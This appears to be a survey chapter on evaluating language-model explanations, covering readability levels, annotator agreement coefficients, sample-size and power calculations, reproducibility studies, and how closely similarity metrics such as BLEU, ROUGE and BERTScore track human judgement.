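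Readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length, didn't separate the levels well either. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, GPT-4's explanations averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduates. Scores within each level varied so much that the three ranges overlapped, mostly between high school and college difficulty. The explanations for higher levels were longer, though, and used rarer words. Three other models showed similar overlap, and one model's averages were almost identical (34, 35 and 31).

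Newer work shows that training can improve on prompting, at least in how difficult the text looks. *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) trained six versions of GPT-4o mini, each for a different level from the first years of school to adulthood. By seven readability formulas combined, these versions hit their target level 36 percentage points more often than prompting did. When 108 adults saw all six answers to a question and assigned each to a different level, their order was close to the intended one, with a rank correlation of 0.76. That result isn't comparable with GPT-4's 50 percent, because ordering six texts side by side is easier than placing one text on its own.

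No children took part in the study by Oh and colleagues. Most participants were university students. One of them gave a clearly written answer about a computing concept the lowest mark for comprehensibility, because young pupils would struggle with the concept itself. The researchers accept that their method adjusts the language without solving this problem. A readability formula can't detect conceptual difficulty. For example, "The spoon takes heat from your hand" has short words but may still baffle a child who thinks cold flows out of the spoon.

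Models don't always write at the right reading level either. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) tested how readable models' explanations of medical diagnoses were for patients with different stated levels of education. One GPT model's explanations ranged from about an 8th-grade to an 11th-grade reading level, depending on the patient's education, but the models' explanations still tended to be harder to read than public health guidance recommends.

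Education is also only a rough guide to what a reader needs. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) notes that the right explanation depends on whether a student wants to understand the syntax, find a bug or grasp a general concept, so two students on the same course could reasonably give the same explanation opposite ratings. Learners also differed in an exploratory analysis by Ai and colleagues, where short explanations by experts helped those who had started with higher scores.

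### Choosing the judges and reporting their scores

Researchers should choose judges according to the quality that matters most to them. People who know the specific subject should judge correctness and completeness, and a few planted errors will show whether they know it well enough. The intended readers should judge whether an explanation is clear and tells them something they need. Crowdworkers can reliably judge only what is visible on the page, such as whether an explanation repeats the question, unless it is meant for the general public. In that case they are intended readers and can also judge whether it is clear and useful.

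If the budget covers both experts and readers, the experts should probably go first. Once they have marked the false explanations, readers can compare the sound ones without having to weigh clarity against errors they can't see. Some false explanations should stay in if the aim is to measure how convincing they are. Researchers should also ask readers what they know about the subject before showing them the explanation, because people find it hard to remember afterwards what they didn't know. Where the intended readers can't take part, as with very young children, teachers are a sensible substitute, but the paper should describe their ratings as predictions about those readers.

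Researchers should report each group's scores separately, because a combined average can depend on how many people from each group signed up. In the study by Feustel and colleagues, pooling all the ratings would give the templates 4.03 for factual correctness and the model 3.80. If experts had supplied less than about 22 percent of the ratings, and each group's averages had stayed the same, the model would have scored higher than the templates.

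There is seldom a good reason to combine the groups' correctness ratings, since a layperson's doubts don't make a true statement less true. Averaging clarity ratings makes more sense if the weights match the real audience. If nine in ten readers of a medical explanation will be patients, patients' ratings should have nine tenths of the weight, and the paper should still report the doctors' ratings next to the patients'.

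## How far do annotators agree, and how many judgements are enough?

Two annotators with the same background will still disagree about some explanations. How often they disagree affects how many judgements a study needs and how closely any automatic score can match the results.

### Correcting for chance

Most agreement coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (*A*o − *A*e) / (1 − *A*e)

*A*o is the observed agreement, the share of explanations to which the annotators gave the same label. *A*e is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 0.5 means that agreement was halfway between chance and perfect. Nobody can observe *A*e directly. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, it depends on a model of how people would assign labels by chance, and different coefficients use different models.

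Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and calculates chance agreement from each one's own label frequencies, while Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's labels. Suppose annotator A approves 80 of 100 explanations and B approves only 40, all of which A also approved. They agree on 60 explanations (40 approvals and 20 rejections). For kappa, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, which gives a coefficient of 0.29. For alpha, the pooled approval rate is 60 percent and chance agreement is about 0.52, which gives 0.17. Alpha is lower because it counts B's strictness as disagreement, while kappa partly allows for it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) calls the two equivalent for two annotators with complete data, but they are nearly equal only if one annotator uses each label about as often as the other does.

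Alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing ratings, and scales on which the difference between 4 and 5 matters less than that between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa can handle such scales too, but only for two annotators.

### When 90 percent agreement gives a kappa below zero

Suppose two annotators label 100 explanations as follows:

| | B: good | B: bad |
|---|---|---|
| A: good | 90 | 5 |
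| A: bad | 5 | 0 |

Suppose two annotators each call 95 of 100 explanations good and give the same label to 90 of the 100. Their observed agreement is 0.90. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Alpha is about the same. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed another coefficient, AC1, for lopsided labels like these. Its chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives a coefficient of 0.89.

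Statisticians disagree about which is better. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats all the ratings as if raters had assigned them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items are very similar.

The low kappa reflects a real problem here, because the two annotators never both marked the same explanation as bad. The labels are therefore unreliable for finding bad explanations to repair, but fairly reliable for estimating how often the system's explanations pass, since both annotators put that rate at 95 percent.

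A high AC1 can arise by chance when annotators approve nearly everything. Two annotators who each approved 95 percent of explanations at random, without reading any, would typically get an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than the pair in the table. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 can't simply be substituted for kappa, because it uses a different model of chance agreement.

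Kappa is zero whenever one annotator gives every item the same label, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. This happened for some sets of items in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). In such cases, kappa can't be used to distinguish a careless annotator from one who saw only good items.

Publishing the whole table is best, because readers can then calculate any coefficient from it. If there is room for only a few numbers, agreement on each label (here, 95 percent for "good" and zero for "bad") is more informative than a single coefficient.

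### Two tax lawyers and 28 legal issues

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real ratings in *From Judgments to Issues*. They had the language model DeepSeek V3 divide Italian tax-court judgments into legal issues and summarise the judge's reasoning on each. Two experts with doctorates in tax law independently rated the results for 28 issues on a scale of 1 to 5, mostly giving 4s and 5s.

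On form, which covered readability and legal terminology, the experts gave the summaries the same score 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point. AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, was 0.98, but kappa was −0.11.

With so few issues, the published averages are enough to reconstruct the scores. Both experts gave 22 summaries a 5, and the other six got a 4 from one expert and a 5 from the other. Like the annotators in the table, the experts never marked down the same summary. If one 4 from each expert had fallen on the same summary, kappa would have risen from −0.11 to 0.26, which shows how unstable it is with 28 issues.

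The experts' ratings for legal language agreed almost perfectly by AC2, at 0.99, but kappa was 0.63. Whenever the more lenient expert marked an issue down, the other did too. Piccioli and colleagues consider AC2 the more faithful measure of the experts' agreement. The AC2 score shows that both experts rated the summaries highly, but not that they agreed on which ones were weaker.

James recommends publishing a confidence interval, the range within which the true coefficient probably lies. This is more useful than calling a coefficient "moderate" or "substantial", since researchers don't agree on the cut-offs for these words.

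### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree because someone was careless, because the criterion was unclear, or because they have different but defensible standards. Researchers can't distinguish between these causes from a low agreement coefficient alone, but they can with a few extra checks.

| Cause | Control items | Same explanation shown again | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Annotator often fails | Answer often changes | Missing, or would fit any explanation |
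| Unclear criterion | Annotator passes the obvious ones | Answer may change on borderline cases | Annotators have answered different questions |
| Different standards | Annotator passes | Answer usually stays the same | Annotators notice the same things but weigh them differently |

Suppose two annotators are judging whether "Wood insulates, so skin touching it loses little warmth" is a complete explanation of why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one. One rejects it because it never mentions metal, and the other accepts it because a reader can work that part out. If one had a textbook in mind and the other a chat with a friend, the criterion was unclear, and naming the intended reader should help. If they had the same reader in mind, they have different standards. The experts in the study by Xu and colleagues disagreed in this second way when they weighed completeness against clarity.

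Researchers can also try new wording for the instructions on fresh explanations. Agreement should rise if the wording was the problem, but will probably stay low if the annotators have different standards. Researchers shouldn't keep rewriting the instructions until everyone agrees. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites an argument by Amidei and colleagues that much of the variation can't and shouldn't be removed, because people differ in knowledge, experience and motivation. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements. These can raise agreement artificially if annotators all take the same shortcut.

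A majority vote works well against carelessness. If three annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. But if the subject is so hard that each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 35 percent.

When readers' standards differ, a majority vote can hide the views of a whole group. Suppose 60 percent of readers find each of 100 explanations clear, and the other 40 percent find them all too technical. The majority of a large panel will call nearly all 100 clear. The individual answers would show whether the same people object each time.

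### What more annotators buy

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between explanations and not from annotators' individual errors. Suppose it is 0.3 for a single annotator, so the other 0.7 is error. Averaging the ratings of *k* annotators leaves the real differences unchanged but divides the error variance by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/*k*). For any single-annotator reliability *r*, this becomes the Spearman-Brown formula:

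reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Annotators per explanation | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation for a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Going from one annotator to three adds 0.26 to reliability, while going from five to ten adds only 0.13. The formula assumes that annotators are equally reliable and make independent errors, so it doesn't account for shared biases, such as a preference for long explanations. The *r* in the formula should be a measure such as the intraclass correlation, which James describes as standard for numerical ratings. A kappa from yes-or-no labels isn't a good substitute when most of the labels are the same.

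The last column of the table gives the limit on how well an automatic score can match the annotators. Imagine a metric that perfectly predicts the average rating from an endless supply of similar annotators. It still can't predict the individual errors of the three who happened to take part. The metric's scores have a variance of 0.3, all of it from real differences. The average of the three ratings has a variance of 0.3 + 0.7/3, or 0.533, and the covariance between the two is 0.3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

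0.3 / √(0.3 × 0.533) = √0.5625 = 0.75

In general, a metric's correlation with the annotators' average rating is limited to the square root of that average's reliability. If the square root is 0.75 for three annotators, a metric that correlates at 0.60 with their average would correlate at about 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 with the average of a very large panel, provided that the reliability estimate is right.

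When two individual annotators correlate at 0.3, a fourth annotator from the same group would correlate with the average of the other three at √0.3 × 0.75, or 0.41. So a metric that reaches 0.50 predicts the panel's average better than another person would, and a metric could reach 0.75. Agreement between annotators is therefore not a hard ceiling for automatic systems, a point for which James cites Richie and colleagues.

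The limit applies to scores for individual explanations. Correlations can be much higher when researchers average the scores of hundreds of explanations per system and correlate those averages, because most of the individual errors cancel out.

### How many explanations to judge

Comparing two systems also requires enough explanations. Suppose that 60 percent of system A's explanations are acceptable and 66 percent of system B's. A study's power is the chance that it will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and one yes-or-no judgement per explanation, the number of explanations needed from each system is:

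*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Here *n* is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2244) / 0.0036, or about 1,010 explanations per system.

Few studies are that large. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that the median human evaluation covers 100 texts. With 100 explanations per system, the study would have only a 14 percent chance of detecting the difference between A and B, and the worse system would score higher nearly one time in five. A sample of 100 can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, such as 60 percent against 78.

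*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reached a similar figure by simulating ratings. The most common design at a major language-processing conference in 2019, with three workers and 100 items, was too small under typical assumptions to reliably detect differences between systems of less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), which evaluated summaries, the power to distinguish systems of similar quality was about 20 percent with 100 summaries and about 50 percent with 500. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) calculates that even a hypothetical annotator with no bias needs many judgements to detect small differences.

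When the number of judgements is fixed and the aim is to compare systems, it is usually better to rate more explanations than to collect more ratings of each. With a single-annotator reliability of 0.3, three ratings for each of 100 explanations give a standard error about 26 percent larger than one rating for each of 300. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* particularly recommends using more workers per item. This does help, and it matters more when testing a metric on individual explanations, because each explanation then needs a reliable score.

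The judgements should also come from more than a handful of people. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared designs that all had 100 documents and three judgements per summary, but used between 3 and 75 annotators in total. Statistical power dropped sharply with few annotators. If only three people make all the judgements, one person's unusual taste affects a third of them.

### Using the same questions for both systems

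If the two systems explain different questions, one of them may happen to get harder ones. Using the same questions removes this source of luck. Suppose annotators judge A and B on the same questions, with these results:

| | B acceptable | B not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A acceptable | 53% | 7% |
| A not acceptable | 13% | 27% |

The systems still score 60 and 66 percent, but their verdicts differ on only 20 percent of the questions. The required number falls to about 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.06²) / 0.06², or roughly 430 questions, which means 860 explanations instead of about 2,020. The reduction is smaller when the verdicts differ more often. If they differed on 40 percent of the questions, the study would need about 860 questions. The analysis must also use a paired test, such as McNemar's, which compares the 13 percent of questions on which only the higher-scoring system got a favourable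 verdict with the 7 percent on which only the other system did. A test that treats the two sets of explanations as unrelated loses most of the benefit.

### What happens when researchers repeat an evaluation

A power calculation accounts for chance variation in the sample, but another team may also recruit different people or interpret the instructions differently. ReproHum, a project involving laboratories in several countries, repeats published human evaluations of language systems to test whether other teams get similar results.

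Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, selected 116 papers from 2018 to 2022 that seemed suitable and affordable to repeat. Fewer than 5 percent had enough public information for this, and 59 did not make clear how many people had taken part. The team wrote to request details on all 116 papers but got replies for only 39 percent. Many who replied had since left their university and no longer had the files. The team obtained full details for 13 percent of the papers, chose six experiments to repeat, and then found flaws in five of them.

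The project therefore began to standardise experiments and correct their errors before repeating them. By 2025 it had results for 26 evaluations, which Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. They measure how much each system's score varies between the original and the repeats, relative to its average. Reproducibility was good (variation up to about 10 percent) for 8 of the 26 evaluations, medium (up to about 30 percent) for 13 and poor (anything higher) for 5.

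One of the worst results came from a task close to judging explanations. Two evaluators checked whether model-written definitions of scientific terms contained errors, and could use the internet to do so. These are the percentages of definitions in which both evaluators found an error:

| System | Original study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

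SVM went from best to worst, and the large differences between systems almost disappeared. With only two evaluators in each study, one unusually strict or lenient person could have a large effect on the results.

Scores can also change while the ranking stays the same. When another team repeated an evaluation of how readable some questions and answers for children were, all three average ratings fell by between 0.57 and 0.94 points on a 5-point scale, but their order did not change. Having the same annotators judge both a new system and an older one is therefore safer than comparing the new system's rating with one from an older paper.

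Two teams repeated a 2020 evaluation of explanations for fact-checking verdicts and reached different conclusions. Annotators ranked one human-written and two generated explanations by how well they covered the important points. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had three doctoral students rank explanations for 40 claims. The overall order matched the original, with the human explanations first, although one student preferred one model's explanations. In their own *ReproHum #0087-01* report, Gao, Ruan and Wan (2024) found drastically different rankings and could not confirm one of the original study's important conclusions. Their annotators may have understood "coverage" differently.

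The original paper reported an agreement coefficient of 0.26, and Loakman and Lin calculated 0.27 from its data for their 40 claims, using an alpha for ordered ranks. Gao and colleagues calculated 0.12 from the raw annotations. A different version of the coefficient could produce a gap like this, so researchers should report exactly which one they used.

Across the 26 evaluations, results tended to be more stable with more evaluators and with three or fewer possible answers. Scores varied by 16 percent on average when people compared texts and by 23 percent when they rated them directly. The evaluations also differed in subject and difficulty, so these patterns don't prove that changing the design would make a study more repeatable.

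### What to report

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a detailed form for recording an evaluation, with questions about the evaluators and the study's statistical power. For a study of explanations, another team would need at least:

- every explanation the annotators judged, along with the question, answer and anything else they saw
- the exact instructions, examples, answer options and screen layout
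- the number of annotators, how the researchers recruited, trained and paid them, and what they knew about the subject
- how many people judged each explanation, how many explanations each person judged, and in what order
- the control items, and the rule for excluding annotators or answers
- each annotator's individual answers, with names removed
- the exact agreement coefficient with its confidence interval, and the sample-size calculation

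Researchers should put these files in a public archive when they publish the paper, because a graduate student's email address may stop working within a few years.

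## How closely do similarity metrics follow human judgement?

A similarity metric can score thousands of generated explanations against a human-written reference in minutes, and it gives the same scores every time. But the scores only measure resemblance to the reference. Whether resemblance tracks quality closely enough for the scores to replace human ratings depends on the metric, the kind of explanation and what the researcher wants to compare.

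### Counting shared words

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count the words, or short sequences of words, that a candidate shares with the reference. ROUGE-1, the simplest of them, counts single words. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

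ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in candidate + words in reference)

The reference for the spoons, "Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster than wood does", has 11 words.

| Candidate | Words | Shared | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: "Metal conducts heat away from the hand slower than wood does" | 11 | 10 | 20/22 = 0.91 |
| Circular: "Metal feels colder than wood does" | 6 | 4 | 8/17 = 0.47 |
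| Valid: "Wood insulates, so skin touching it loses little warmth" | 9 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |

As with the plain share of shared words, this is the reverse of a careful reader's order.

Counting longer sequences doesn't help. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words and gives 0.80, 0.27 and 0. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps, and its scores here are the same as ROUGE-1's.

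BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean. For the wrong candidate, the four precisions are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8, which gives about 0.70. The circular and valid candidates share no four-word sequence with the reference, so both score 0, although many programs adjust the formula to avoid zeros. The single word "metal" would have perfect single-word precision, and BLEU does not measure recall, so a brevity penalty lowers the score of any candidate shorter than the reference.

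METEOR also accepts matching word stems and synonyms. It combines precision and recall, then lowers the score if the matching words are split into many separate chunks. It might match "warmth" with "heat", which would help the valid candidate a little. But most of that explanation is about what wood does, and the reference has no synonyms for "insulates" or "loses".

### Comparing learned representations

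BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It uses BERT, an early language model, to turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. The score then takes three steps:

1. Compare every word of the candidate with every word of the reference, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
2. Take the best match for each candidate word and average these to get precision. Do the same for each reference word to get recall.
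3. Combine precision and recall into an F1 score.

A metric that compares embeddings can give "skin" partial credit for resembling "hand". But "slower" and "faster" also tend to have similar embeddings, because people use them in similar sentences, so the wrong candidate would probably still rank first.

BLEURT is a version of BERT that outputs a score for the two texts directly. Its developers first trained it on Wikipedia sentences paired with randomly altered copies, using signals that included BLEU and ROUGE scores. They then trained it on people's ratings of translations.

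### Correlations with people's ratings

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) tested these metrics on free-text explanations of Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others. In one diagram, a burglary or an earthquake could set off an alarm. People wrote the explanations, so the study doesn't cover model output. Other people rated them from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers used explanations with top marks on both as references and discarded those on which raters were closely split between good and bad, which left 142 explanations.

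In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) collected human ratings of free-text explanations that four models generated for their answers to questions about images. Three annotators judged each explanation. They first had to answer the question themselves, and then rated whether the explanation justified the answer as "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no". The ratings covered 3,566 explanations, all for correct answers.

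In *Chain of Explanation* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023), models explained why tweets with no openly hateful words were hateful. Crowdworkers agreed poorly with each other, so the researchers hired three research assistants to rate the explanations for informativeness and clarity. Removing contested cases left 68 explanations.

The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the human scores in these three studies.

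| Metric | Bayesian networks: informativeness | Bayesian networks: clarity | Images: justifies the answer | Hate speech: informativeness | Hate speech: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

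All the correlations are positive, and none is above 0.50. Annotators' inconsistency partly explains why they aren't higher. BERTScore and BLEURT mostly do better than the metrics that count words, but the studies are too small to establish by how much. With 142 explanations, a correlation of 0.39 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.52, so BLEURT's lead over BLEU-1 on the Bayesian networks may be due to chance.

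In the study by Clinciu and colleagues, the two human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82, far more closely than any metric correlated with either. But 0.82 is not a fair target for a metric, because the same people gave both ratings and their overall impression of an explanation could affect both. Discarding the contested explanations, however, probably made the ratings easier for metrics to match, because most of the remaining explanations were clearly good or clearly bad.

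Similarity metrics can fail to separate a bad explanation from a good one. One explanation in that study read, "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" Its median ratings were 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity, while another explanation of the same diagram got 7 for both. ROUGE-1 gave the bad explanation a higher score than the good one (0.36 to 0.25), and BERTScore gave both 0.20. Only BLEURT gave the good one a clearly higher score (0.51 to 0.30).

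In the image study, the results depended heavily on the questions. On VQA-X, a dataset of fairly simple questions about images, METEOR's correlation with human judgement was 0.44. On VCR, whose questions are about scenes from films and require guesses about what people want or will do next, the best metric reached only 0.14, and BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr, a related word-counting metric, had no statistically significant correlation. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same answer. In their example, a girl is happy "because she has a big smile on her face" or "because her team just scored a goal". Both can be right, but a metric that compares one with the other will give a low score.

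There is also no single best metric. METEOR ranked last for informativeness on the Bayesian networks but almost first on the images. Of ten metrics, BLEURT was the weakest on VQA-X and the strongest on e-SNLI-VE, two of the three image datasets.

For hate speech, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L followed informativeness about twice as closely as clarity. The table shows that they also followed informativeness more closely for Bayesian networks, but by a smaller margin. Huang and colleagues say that the two results don't match, but both studies used so few explanations that the difference could easily be chance.

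A metric can also rise because the model has been given words that the metric counts. When Huang and colleagues told their best model which group a tweet was aimed at, its BLEU-1 score rose from 45.5 to 61.8 out of 100, but the reference explanations usually name that group. People rated only the explanations from the full method, so the study can't show how much the extra information would have helped readers.

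*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with human votes on free-text explanations for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions also used in the GPT-3 comparison. Both metrics' scores were consistent with the human votes on grammar but clearly differed from them on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. People still approved of many explanations with low BLEU scores.

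### Newer tests on long answers

Recent studies have mostly turned to long answers. Many of these are effectively free-text explanations, but others give instructions, opinions or plain facts, so the results apply less directly to explanations. Xu and colleagues had already asked experts to compare answers from Reddit and found that none of twelve automatic metrics fully matched the experts' choices.

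Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected human ratings of correctness and informativeness for 2,079 answers from seven models. On WikiEval, which contains factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L and BERTScore both correlated with the human ratings at about 0.56, higher than in any study in the table. On ANTIQUE, which contains open questions from Yahoo! Answers, the correlations were −0.08 and −0.24. ANTIQUE is the more relevant dataset for explanations because about 31 percent of its answers were to questions asking for a reason.

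A factual question has few correct answers, so a good answer will probably share names and terms with the reference, but good answers to an open question can have almost nothing in common. Both metrics also gave lower scores to longer answers, since every extra sentence adds words that the reference doesn't contain, even when the sentence is useful.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) tests whether metrics can choose the better of two answers. It contains 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese, with questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and from Chinese examinations. Experts picked the better answer or declared a tie.

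| Method | English: same verdict as experts | Chinese: same verdict as experts |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 42.8% | 52.6% |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 52.4% |

On the Chinese comparisons, neither metric did better than judging answers by length alone. Fan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing pairs of answers of similar quality, such as two with nearly the same number of votes. A metric that fails here may still distinguish a decent answer from nonsense.

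The test favours similarity metrics in one respect, because the experts also worked from a reference. They listed its key points and checked which answer covered more of them, so the metrics' poor results can't be due to the experts looking for something the reference lacked. Two long answers on the same topic share a lot of vocabulary with any reference, and the few words that carry a key point hardly affect the score.

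### One explanation or a whole system

These correlations mostly concern individual texts, and correlations between whole systems' average scores can be much higher.

Suppose that 10 percent of the variation in people's scores comes from which system wrote the explanation, and that the same is true of a metric's scores. The metric and the people agree perfectly on how good each system is overall. Within each system, however, their scores are unrelated. Over individual explanations, the correlation is then only 0.10. If researchers average 100 explanations per system, the unrelated part of the variance shrinks from 0.9 to 0.009, and the correlation between the averages becomes

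0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) = 0.92

This metric would be excellent for ranking the systems but useless for picking the best of five explanations from one of them.

Averaging a metric's scores can't remove an error that affects all of a system's explanations. If system A writes longer explanations than system B, and the metric penalizes length, A's average will be too low however many explanations the researchers include.

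Xian and colleagues calculated BERTScore's correlation with human judgement on ANTIQUE separately for each of seven models, and got values from −0.10 to 0.26, with a mean of about 0.02. They report an average of −0.24, which is lower than all seven values, so it is probably the correlation over all the answers pooled together. Pooling could produce such a figure if the models with better answers also wrote ones that looked less like the references, perhaps because they were longer. Ranking the models by BERTScore would then put some of the worse ones ahead of the better ones.

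A high correlation between system averages also means little if there are only a few systems. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so a metric that ordered them at random would match the human ranking perfectly about 4 percent of the time. A researcher who tried ten unrelated random metrics would have roughly a one in three chance of finding at least one perfect match.

### Why adding more metrics rarely helps

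Many papers report several metrics in the hope that one will catch what another misses. This works only if the metrics make different mistakes. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether they do on nine datasets of dialogue, image descriptions, summaries and translations. None consists of explanations. For each text, the researchers ranked the systems by each metric and by each human criterion, such as readability. They then measured how often two rankings put a pair of systems in opposite orders.

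| Rankings compared | Average share of pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| Two human criteria | 0.16 |
| Two automatic metrics | 0.20 |
| One human criterion and one automatic metric | 0.35 |

Ten systems form 45 pairs. Two automatic metrics would typically order about 9 of those pairs differently, while a metric and a human criterion would differ on about 16. Unrelated rankings would differ on about half. The metrics' rankings are therefore much closer to one another than to human rankings, and this is true of newer metrics such as BERTScore as well as BLEU and ROUGE.

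Colombo and colleagues also trained a model to predict human scores from all the automatic metrics together. The correlation between its predictions and the human scores rarely rose above 0.4, and adding newer metrics to the older ones brought only small gains. People's scores on the other criteria predicted their score on a given criterion much better, even though the criteria were supposed to measure different things. The researchers explain this by suggesting that good systems tend to be good in every respect. The same pattern could arise if a rater's overall impression affected every score.

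The automatic methods in *LFQA-E* often disagreed with one another, which seems to contradict this result, but only one of them, ROUGE, was a similarity metric. The rest were language models acting as judges and other trained models. *LFQA-E* also used pairs of answers that were hard to tell apart, and methods that are often wrong on such pairs will tend to disagree. Disagreement can mean that all the methods are unreliable, so it doesn't necessarily make them worth combining.

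*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) found that combining metrics also failed for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for a model to change its prediction. For example, a mushroom that the model called poisonous might be classified as edible if it had another smell. The 167 participants saw these explanations as tables with the changes highlighted and a brief description, so the results aren't about free text. The metrics measured properties such as how many features had changed and how close the altered case was to real data, so they weren't similarity metrics either.

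Only one of seven metrics, the trust score, correlated with overall human ratings across the 85 explanations (0.31). It measures how much closer the altered case is to the predicted class than to any other. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value. They were low partly because people had opposite preferences on different topics. People preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but preferred explanations that covered more for predictions about obesity.

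Liedeker and colleagues then tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics. Most of the resulting models predicted people's ratings worse than guessing the average rating every time. In the example the researchers describe in detail, satisfaction with explanations about heart disease, the best combination used three metrics and explained 33 percent of the variation in ratings. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

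Even the 33 percent is probably too high, because it is the best result of 127 attempts. But the study had only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, and a model with seven inputs will easily overfit so few examples. The failure of the larger combinations is therefore weak evidence that the metrics contain nothing useful. Colombo and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they had about 270,000 scores and still found a low limit, although for other kinds of text.

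### Metrics trained on human ratings

Researchers can train a model directly on people's ratings of explanations instead of combining existing metrics. Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-Checking Explanations with Transformers*, using free-text explanations of why a claim is true or false. Smaller language models wrote 2,621 explanations, and three crowdworkers judged each one. The researchers trained separate models on 2,100 of these explanations and tested them on the other 521. The models predicted overall quality and four yes-or-no judgements: whether the explanation contradicted its source article, contradicted itself, included invented information, or was convincing.

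The yes-or-no predictions were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. Accuracy would have been misleading because only 135 of the 2,621 explanations counted as self-contradictory, so a metric that always answered "no" would have been right 95 percent of the time. The best model reached about 0.7 on the more objective questions, such as contradiction. The trained models barely beat simple baselines on convincingness and overall quality, although their quality scores correlated mildly with people's.

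Contradiction may be easier to predict than convincingness because it is visible in the text, while convincingness depends on the reader. The difference may also come from how Feher and colleagues prepared the labels. All three crowdworkers agreed on only 12 to 24 percent of the explanations, depending on the question, so the researchers discarded the answers of workers who often disagreed with the others. They used ChatGPT to break the resulting ties about contradiction and invented information, but not those about convincingness. Some of the labels behind the 0.7 therefore came from a language model, and these may be easier for another model to predict than a person's answers.

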